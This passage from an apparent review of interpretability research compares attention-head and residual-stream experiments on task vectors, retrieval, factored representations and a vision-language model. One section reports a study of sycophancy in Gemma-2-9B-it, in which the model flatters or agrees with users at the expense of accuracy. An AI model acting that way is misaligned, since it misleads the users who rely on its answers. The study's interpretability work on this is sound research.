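The heads with the strongest effect on behaviour are thus almost entirely different from those that best encode the concept. The two rankings overlap more further down. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 100 heads in each ranking have 28 in common, while two random sets of 100 from the model's 1,024 heads would share about 10.

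Opiełka and colleagues compared the two kinds of vector on prompts that mix three antonym examples with two English-to-French translations and then give a word such as "salty". Without an added vector, Llama 3.1 70B tends to translate the word and assigns the antonym "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows which token's probability increased most when they added an antonym vector taken from each format.

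| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open questions in French | "su", a fragment of a French word (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector taken from multiple-choice prompts also carried over the bracket that answers begin with in that format. A patch can therefore transfer features of its source prompt along with the operation, and testing in only one format would not reveal this.

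Concept vectors are more consistent, but they had little effect on prompts with no examples, so they seem to strengthen a task the prompt already suggests rather than introduce one. When the team patched single heads from one format into shuffled prompts in another, the top five always included heads from the function-vector set and never included concept heads. The largest effect of any head ranged from 0.41 (French to English) to 0.01 (French to multiple choice). But shuffled examples don't suggest a task, so this test favours heads that can introduce one. The mixed prompts show that concept heads can also influence the answer.

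### A stress test with four kinds of evidence

Todd and colleagues began with heads that pass a transfer test. Most claims about a head's role begin elsewhere, with an ablation that does damage or a classifier that can read something from the head's output. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asked whether heads that pass those weaker tests also pass a transfer test. He separates four kinds of evidence:

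- *Necessity.* Setting the head's output to zero harms one kind of task more than others.
- *Decodability.* A simple classifier can tell from the head's output which task or operation the prompt calls for.
- *Ablation reversal.* After the ablation, putting the head's original output back at certain positions of the same prompt repairs the damage.
- *Cross-prompt transfer.* Moving the head's output into a prompt that calls for another operation makes the model carry out the source prompt's operation, and does so more than matched controls.

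Quirke tested the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on five kinds of task, with 25 prompts each: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers (such as odd or even), dates and clock times. Adding factual recall as a comparison made 18 combinations of model and task. In 13 of them, Quirke found a set of five heads whose removal clearly harmed that task more than the others. A classifier could identify the kind of task from the outputs of such sets with 76 to 93% accuracy.

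Transfer was harder to test. Excluding factual recall, there are 15 combinations of model and task, and about 8 of them went through the full procedure with matched controls. These include every model and every remaining kind of task.

The clearest example is clock times in Qwen. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, cutting its probability to about 15% of its former value. The largest drop on any other kind of task was 0.486. The leading head in the set is head 0 in the first layer. Restoring its output at the positions of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from its removal, while restoring it at the positions of the answer repaired only 6%. The model therefore needs this head while processing the question. The head's output may indicate to later layers whether to add or subtract, but these results don't establish that.

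For the transfer test, suppose the source prompt is a question about the time three hours *after* four o'clock, and the target prompt is about the time three hours *before* four. The source answer is seven and the target answer is one. If the head carried "add", moving its output into the target should make "seven" more likely. In Quirke's experiment, the log-probability of the source answer rose by 1.209, which multiplies the probability by about 3.4.

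In the control, the source and target prompts require the same operation but differ in other ways, so there is no new operation to transfer. Patching still raised the log-probability of the source answer by 1.338, making that answer about 3.8 times as likely. The increase was 0.129 smaller when the operation changed, so changing the operation added nothing to the effect. Unrelated candidates and answers in an impossible format also became more likely. Quirke concludes that the patch carried the general context of the source prompt and had no effect specific to addition.

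A head in the first layer can read only token embeddings, so it is not a likely place for a finished decision about which operation to use. But the other heads that passed the repair test, some of them in much later layers, did no better:

| Model and task | Head or set | Damage repaired at prompt positions | Change in source answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | layer 0, head 0 | 0.82 | +1.209 (control +1.338) |
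| Llama, number properties | layer 0, head 5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | layer 8, head 11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | layer 6, head 4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | layer 25, head 12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | all five heads | 0.98 | −0.006 |
| Mistral, comparison | layer 8, head 1 | 0.95 | matched by controls |
| Mistral, comparison | all five heads | 0.83 | matched by controls |

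Another case shows why the model's answer has to change before we can say that a head's function carried over. In head 15 of Qwen's layer 14, Quirke found a group of directions related to choosing an item by order, such as the largest or smallest. Injecting the corresponding signal into a later layer raised the source answer's log-probability by 0.222, and stronger injections had larger effects. But no answers changed on prompts where the model was close to undecided, and source prompts with the same answer but a different operation could have a similar effect.

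### Could the test have detected a transfer?

Repeated negative results might only mean that the method is too weak, so Quirke tried it on two cases where something transferable should exist. He took a function vector for comparison tasks from examples and added it to Qwen prompts that left the task open, which raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt explicitly called for the opposite operation, the same vector had no effect (the success rate was 0.00 before and after). The head experiments also used prompts that call for a competing operation, so this control does not show that the method would work there.

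The other case was a transformer with two layers and four heads, which Quirke trained three times to add and subtract single digits, keeping only the last digit of the result. In one of the three trained models, the residual stream held the choice of operation in a compact form. Adding the difference between the average vectors for the two operations made that model switch operations on 94% of prompts, up from 4%, while the strongest random vector of the same length reached 33%. The other two models formed no such representation, so they could not serve as a test. This control involves a competing operation, but it concerns the residual stream of a tiny model and not the output of a head in a large one.

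The override failed in Qwen, but Hendel and colleagues' task vectors overrode conflicting examples. Hendel and colleagues replaced the whole residual vector at the last token, while Quirke added a direction to it. The competing task also came from examples in Hendel's experiment and from an explicit instruction in Quirke's. Either difference could explain the contrasting results.

Quirke also tested two-step problems, such as (a + b) × c, by adding the vector that separates plus from minus to Qwen's residual stream. The operation was easy to decode, but none of 32 attempts in either direction produced the answer for the other operation. With so few attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 11%. In one direction, the vector had little effect of any kind on problems of this form, which weakens that half of the result. An attempt to repeat the experiment in Llama failed its preliminary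 checks.

Quirke says explicitly that these results do not rule out a head that carries a transferable operation. They cover selected heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using fixed templates and tasks close to arithmetic. Most of the head results lack confidence intervals, and an operation might be in MLPs, in the residual stream or in groups of heads that he did not test. He also chose heads by how much damage removing them causes, while Todd and colleagues chose function-vector heads by whether their outputs restore a task. Different selection methods in this field pick sets of heads that overlap little, so function-vector heads might pass the tests that these heads failed.

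None of the tasks involves moving a name, so the test would need adapting for name movers. A name mover's output carries a value, the name, so it should fail to transfer an operation even if the head only copies names. A fair test would check whether a name mover's output transfers the name, and whether an S-inhibition head's output transfers the choice between names to sentences from other templates.

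## Whether head-level and residual-stream experiments agree

The original studies of task vectors and function vectors differed too much in method to show whether residual-stream and head-level experiments support the same explanation of a behaviour. A better comparison applies both kinds of intervention to the same model and the same kind of prompt. In the few studies that do this, the residual-stream results are usually simpler than the head-level ones.

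### Moving a question into another prompt

Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, studied retrieval, in which a model answers a request by finding an item in the context. They built 15 tasks, from answering questions about short stories to completing lines of Python, and tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt x consists of a request R and a context C, and R(C) is the right answer. Within a task, any request can be combined with any context.

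They ran the model on prompt x₁, stored the residual vector at the last position n and layer L, and put it in the same place in a run on prompt x₂:

output = M( x₂ | zₙᴸ ← zₙᴸ(x₁) )

Here M is the model and zₙᴸ is the residual vector. All earlier positions keep their values from x₂, so later heads can still attend to the second story but not to the first.

Suppose prompt 1 is about Christopher in Valencia and asks for the city, while prompt 2 is about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character's name. The table shows how the answer from Pythia-2.8b, a 32-layer model, depends on the patched layer.

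| Patched layer | Answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 13 | R₂(C₂): question 2, story 2 | "Bob" |
| Around 16 | R₁(C₂): question 1, story 2 | "Paris" |
| 27 and later | R₁(C₁): question 1, story 1 | "Valencia" |

"Paris" is the wrong answer to both prompts as written, but we would expect it if the vector at layer 16 carried the question from prompt 1 and not yet an answer. Variengien and Winsor call this *request-patching*. When they patched at layer 15 or 16, the model answered the first prompt's question about the second prompt's story as accurately as it answers ordinary prompts. When they patched at layer 14, it did no better than if it had answered a random question about the story. They suggest that the model processes the question at earlier positions and heads then move the result to the last position.

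The patch transfers an operation from one prompt to another and overrides a competing question in the target prompt. It replaces the whole vector at the last position, as in Hendel and colleagues' task-vector experiments, so the experiment does not show which part of the vector holds the question.

Variengien and Winsor repeated the experiment on the 106 pairs of model and task in which the model answered more than 70% of prompts correctly. In 98 of these pairs, patching at the best layer gave R₁(C₂) at least 70% of the probability the model normally gives the right answer. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results favours the hypothesis somewhat, but on a question-answering task the patch worked across a band of layers, roughly 40% to 80% of the way through, in every model that could solve the task. The patch also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after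 it in the other. The main exception was an abstract pattern-matching task, where the effect seemed to be absent in large models.

### Heads that retrieve only one city

If the patched vector holds only the question, the model has to get "Paris" from the story in later layers. Variengien and Winsor looked for the components that do this in Pythia-2.8b. They path-patched the direct route from each head and MLP to the logits, using its output on a prompt with a different question, and listed the components that accounted for more than 3% of the total effect on each prompt.

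On average, the lists for two prompts overlapped by only 18%. Repeating the measurement on the same prompt, and changing only the prompts that supplied the replacement outputs, gave an overlap of 83%, so most of the variation is not noise from the method. Comparing only prompts with the same question raised the overlap to 23% for cities, 33% for names and 56% for the time of day.

Part of the variation comes from heads that retrieve a city only when it has a particular name. Head 22.9 attends to the city and raises its logit if the city is Cusco, and head 20.3 does the same for Valencia. Both heads contribute little for other cities. So no single set of heads retrieves the answer on every prompt, although retrieval always takes place in the late layers.

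The 18% figure covers MLPs as well as heads, and the largest direct contributions came from late MLPs. The cut-off also exaggerates the differences, as it does in automated circuit searches. The city-specific heads are harder to dismiss, because their contribution nearly disappears when the city changes. But this part of the study covers only one task in one model, and Variengien and Winsor describe it as preliminary.

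They also checked whether the patched question activates the model's normal retrieval heads. They took prompts that asked for the season of a story and patched in a question about the main character's name. The model then gave the name with an average probability of 0.69, and the probability of the season fell from 0.51 to almost zero. The heads that had attended to the season stopped doing so, and others began attending to the name. Attention to the name was only 7% lower than in a control where the prompt asked for the name in the same stories, and the heads' direct contributions were 11% lower. So the heads respond to the patched vector much as they would to a real question.

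Changing only where the heads attend does not reproduce the patch's full effect. When Variengien and Winsor gave every head the attention over the story that it would have with the name question, without patching the residual stream, the probability of the name reached only 0.14. The late MLPs contributed less than they did after the residual patch, which suggests that they also respond to the question, an effect that an account of retrieval based only on attention patterns would leave out.

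### Different divisions of labour with the same sum

A stable residual-stream result and a varying set of heads are compatible because later components receive only the sum of the heads' outputs. Suppose that at the last position, two heads in the same layer have to write 4 units along direction u for one variable and 2 units along a perpendicular direction w for another. They can do this in many ways:

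| Division | Head 1 writes | Head 2 writes | Sum | Sum without head 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One variable each | 4u | 2w | 4u + 2w | 2w |
| Both variables in both heads | 3u + w | u + w | 4u + 2w | u + w |
| Partly cancelling | 6u − w | −2u + 3w | 4u + 2w | −2u + 3w |

Patching the residual vector after this layer would have the same effect in all three cases. But zero-ablating head 1 would remove the first variable completely in the first case, leave a quarter of it in the second, and reverse its sign in the third.

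For any vector d, adding d to one head's output and subtracting it from the other's leaves the sum unchanged. Real heads have less freedom than this, because the same weights have to work on every prompt. But if two heads in a layer always attend to position j with the same weight aⱼ, then for any matrix D

Σⱼ aⱼ (W₁ + D) xⱼ + Σⱼ aⱼ (W₂ − D) xⱼ = Σⱼ aⱼ (W₁ + W₂) xⱼ

where W₁ and W₂ are their OV matrices. So part of one head's function could move to the other without changing the model's output on any prompt, provided that each new matrix still fits within the width of a head. If the heads attend differently, or are in different layers, this exact exchange no longer works in general. A head in layer 10 would notice if something that used to arrive from layer 9 arrived only after layer 10.

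A trained model has fixed weights, so its heads divide the work in a particular way that experiments can measure, though the division can vary with the prompt. Training rewards Pythia-2.8b for predicting "Cusco" when the story is set there, regardless of whether it uses the same head for Cusco as for Valencia.

### Separate variables updated by shared heads

Researchers don't know in advance which variables an ordinary language model's residual stream should contain, but artificial data can avoid this problem. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, generated sequences from five hidden processes, or "factors", that run side by side. At every step each process emits a symbol, and the model receives one token that stands for the combination of all five, with nothing in the token to show that it has parts. Three processes have 3 possible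 symbols each and two have 4, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens.

To predict the next token well, a model has to estimate the current state of the five hidden processes. Each state is a point in three-dimensional space, but one dimension is fixed because probabilities add up to 1. A single joint estimate would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, whereas five separate estimates need only 5 × (3 − 1) = 10. After training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the model's activations, and each process had its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. Larger models, which had enough dimensions for the joint estimate, gave similar results.

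*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested whether separate variables, like these five, are updated by separate groups of heads in transformers trained on factored processes. The heads did not have to divide along the same lines as the variables, because each variable's update constrains only the heads' total contribution to its subspace. A head can specialise in one variable, combine with others to update one, or contribute to several. Which of these happens depends on the number of heads, the course of training and the spectrum of the data-generating process, which determines how the influence of past tokens fades.

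The attention pattern of a single head can therefore be hard to interpret even when the heads together carry out an exactly known computation. To recover that computation, the ICML paper introduces *effective subspace attention*, a number that combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV circuits write into a given subspace. A simplified version shows the idea. For one variable and one earlier token, multiply each head's attention to that token by how strongly its OV circuit passes on the variable, then add up the results:

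| Invented model | Head 1 | Head 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 2.0 |

Head 1 looks like the main head for this variable in model A, and head 2 does in model B, but the earlier token has the same total influence on the variable in both models. The equal totals suggest that the models share one mechanism, although a head-by-head comparison would suggest two.

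The result shows that heads can share the work of updating perfectly separate variables. It doesn't show how often language models work this way, since text does not come from five independent processes. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* offers some indirect evidence by comparing language models trained from different random starting weights. Heads in the middle layers differed most between training runs, while the residual stream was comparatively stable. We would expect this if training constrains the sum more tightly than its division among heads. But the comparison measures how similar the heads' representations are, and two heads with different representations could still do the same job. The division also depends on training choices, since weight decay, which keeps weights small, made heads considerably more stable.

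### A compact representation with no dedicated head

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) compared attention heads with the residual stream in Gemma-2-9B-it, a 2024 Google model. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. The model responded to 948 situations involving social pressure, each under a neutral system prompt and three others that encouraged warm, flattering and conflict-avoiding agreement respectively.

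To study the residual stream, they subtracted the activation under the neutral prompt from the activation under each of the other prompts in the same situation. For each kind of agreement, they then found the eight directions that captured most of this difference. They added the average difference along these directions to neutral runs and measured how much of the change in behaviour they recovered. Separately, they removed the directions from runs with the corresponding system prompt. The removal score is 0 if removing these directions has no more effect than removing random ones, and 1 if it has as much effect as zeroing the whole vector. They also ablated each of the 96 heads in six layers and looked for heads that mattered more for one kind of agreement than for the other two.

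| Kind of agreement | Behaviour recovered by adding the directions | Effect of removing them | Selective heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.86 | 0.063 | 26 |
| Flattering | 0.98 | 0.008 | 0 |
| Conflict-avoiding | 0.40 | 0.012 | 0 |

Flattery has the most compact representation in the residual stream but no dedicated head. Jain and colleagues conclude that a representation can be compact while the computation behind it is spread across shared heads. The example with directions u and w shows that this is possible.

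Their evidence for it is weaker than the contrast in the table suggests, because they tested the two levels differently. They got the score of 0.98 by adding directions, but used removal to search for heads. Removing the flattery directions from the residual stream also had almost no effect. A closer comparison would insert head outputs from flattering runs into neutral ones and measure how much of the flattering behaviour they recover.

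All three kinds of agreement also share a dominant direction, so adding the flattery directions may partly produce general sycophancy. The search for heads covered only six of the model's 42 layers, and another layer may contain a flattery head. Even the heads selective for warm agreement are far from a complete mechanism, since ablating the most important of them together produced less than 5% of the layer's causal effect.

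The head-level and residual-stream results also pointed to different situations. The heads associated with warm agreement were most active in emotional, personal situations, whereas the corresponding residual directions had their largest causal effect when the user appealed to the opinion of a group. This again compares two different quantities, because a head's activity does not measure its effect.

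### Following a location through a vision-language model

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, compared the two levels more closely, using activation patching at both. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which takes images as well as text. Each image was a strip of panels, with a shape and a letter in every panel, and a typical question was "What is the letter inside the star?" The model wrote its answer after a colon.

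The source and target prompts had different images and questions, chosen so that each kind of information a patch could carry would make the model answer with a different letter. Suppose the star is in panel 5 of the source image. The model gives the letter in panel 5 of the source image if the patch carries the source's answer, but the letter in panel 5 of the *target* image if the patch carries only the panel's location.

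Patching the residual vector at the colon at layers up to 20 left the target's answer unchanged in at least 99.6% of cases. Patching at layers 23 to 29 made the model give the target's letter at the source's location. Patching from layer 30 onward made it copy the source's letter in at least 95% of cases. This resembles the three stages that Variengien and Winsor found, except that the middle stage carries a location instead of a question. The model has used the question to find the right panel by the time the information reaches the colon.

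To find the heads involved, Gandikota and colleagues patched all 1,152 heads one at a time and ranked them on 200 pairs of prompts. They used another 100 pairs to choose how many heads to put in each group, then tested the groups on 500 new pairs.

| Group | What it does | Part patched | Source's location transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 binding heads, layers 15–21 | match the word "star" to a panel | outputs, at the shape word | 85.9% |
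| 16 relay heads, mostly layers 19–23 | carry the panel's location to the colon | values read at the colon | 87.5% |
| 32 gaze heads, layers 19–34 | attend to that panel | queries, at the colon | 74.0% |

When the team patched random heads from the same layers instead of the binding or gaze heads, the location transferred in at most 0.1% of cases. When they patched the binding heads but kept the gaze heads' queries at their original values, the model gave its original answer 98.4% of the time. The transferred location therefore affects the answer through the gaze heads. For this part of the task, the head-level and residual-stream experiments agree on what information moves and roughly when it arrives, and the head-level experiments also identify which heads move it.

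The letter can also reach the answer without the gaze heads. When the team blocked these heads' attention to the image, the model still answered correctly in 88.2% of cases, because tokens between the shape word and the colon had also picked up the letter. Blocking both routes reduced accuracy to 2.6%. The binding heads generalised better than the gaze heads. The same binding heads worked when the question referred to a colour instead of a shape, but retrieving a shape or a drawn object instead of a letter involved partly different gaze heads.

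One result seems to contradict the others. At the shape word, patching the residual vector transferred the location only weakly, although patching the 16 binding heads there worked in most cases. This is probably because the binding heads span seven layers, and the relay heads begin reading from the shape word before the last binding heads have finished. After an early residual patch, later binding heads still add the target's own location, and by the time of a late patch, some relay heads have already read it. Patching all the binding heads covers all seven layers. A weak effect from patching one layer therefore doesn't show that the residual stream lacks the information.

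Other questions had several correct panels, and the model had to list their letters separated by commas, choosing the next panel after each letter. A classifier identified that choice from the residual vector at the comma with 98.0% accuracy at layer 18 and 100.0% at layer 20. In a causal test, the team changed the model's record of how far it had got in the list, which changed the next letter. Restoring the comma's original residual vector at layer 23 or later brought back the original letter in 99.4% of cases.

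Gandikota and colleagues found that the model chooses the next panel gradually over layers 20 to 25. No small group of heads makes this choice. In the same model and on closely related prompts, the residual stream holds both the location of the requested panel and the choice of the next one, but small groups of heads are responsible only for the location.

### What the benchmark compares on IOI

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) does not compare heads with the residual stream on IOI, although it includes that task and has separate tracks for circuits and variables. The circuit track scores sets of components and connections. The variable track uses residual-stream vectors for its other tasks, but its IOI baselines use only the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small.

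The two tracks also measure success differently. In the circuit track, a method produces circuits of many sizes, and its score is the average distance between their performance and the full model's, so zero is best. On IOI, a widely used method for selecting connections had scores of 0.01 to 0.04 in GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. The corresponding method for selecting whole heads and MLPs did worse, with scores of 0.19 to 0.27, partly because the benchmark counts all outgoing connections of a selected component towards the circuit's size.

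The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, the position of the repeated name and the name itself, and the variable track tests whether researchers can separate them. Much as Wang and colleagues had done, Mueller and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the logit difference from the two signals. They then measured how far patched models deviated from its predictions, with lower errors being better.

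| What they patched | Error for position | Error for name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole head outputs | 2.45 | 2.82 |
| Subspaces learned with DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |

The best assignment of whole heads assigned the position signal to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and the name signal to head 8.10. Using subspaces of the heads' outputs instead reduced the error by 10% for the position and 26% for the name. This suggests that each head carries some of both signals, as in the second row of the example with u and w. The evidence is only moderate because DAS learns its subspaces from the formula's predictions and has many more ways to fit them than a choice among four heads does.

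A later competition kept the two tracks separate. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions produced better circuits. In the variable track, non-linear methods improved results substantially. Neither result shows whether a variable in the residual stream depends on the same heads across prompts.

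The closest comparison on indirect object identification (IOI) still comes from earlier work on the position signal in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues reversed the model's average preference by patching one direction in the residual stream, and Wang and colleagues reversed it by patching all four S-inhibition heads. The residual-stream and head-level results therefore agree when the heads are patched as a group.

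### What a disagreement can refute

The residual vector is a sum, so replacing all its terms with their values from another prompt gives the same result as replacing the whole vector. When head-level and residual-stream experiments seem to disagree, the head-level experiment must have changed only some of the terms, intervened at different positions or layers, or used a different kind of test. The sycophancy study compared adding with removing, and the weak result at the shape word came from patching a single layer.

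Once those differences are accounted for, a disagreement can still refute a claim about heads. The results from Pythia-2.8b count against the claim that one small set of heads retrieves the answer to every question about a story. Head 22.9 might still be dedicated to a narrower job, such as retrieving "Cusco", but finding out would require testing it on ordinary text. The results also don't show that retrieval happens without heads, since some head has to move information about the city to the last position.

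Head-level variation does not refute the residual-stream account either. The vector at layer 16 could hold the question even if different heads retrieve Cusco and Valencia. The account would be wrong about that vector if patching it failed to transfer the question to new stories or other wordings.

A successful residual-stream patch is a poor guide to editing heads. In the example with two heads, all three models would pass the same residual-stream test, but removing head 1 would delete the first variable in only one of them and would reverse its sign in another.
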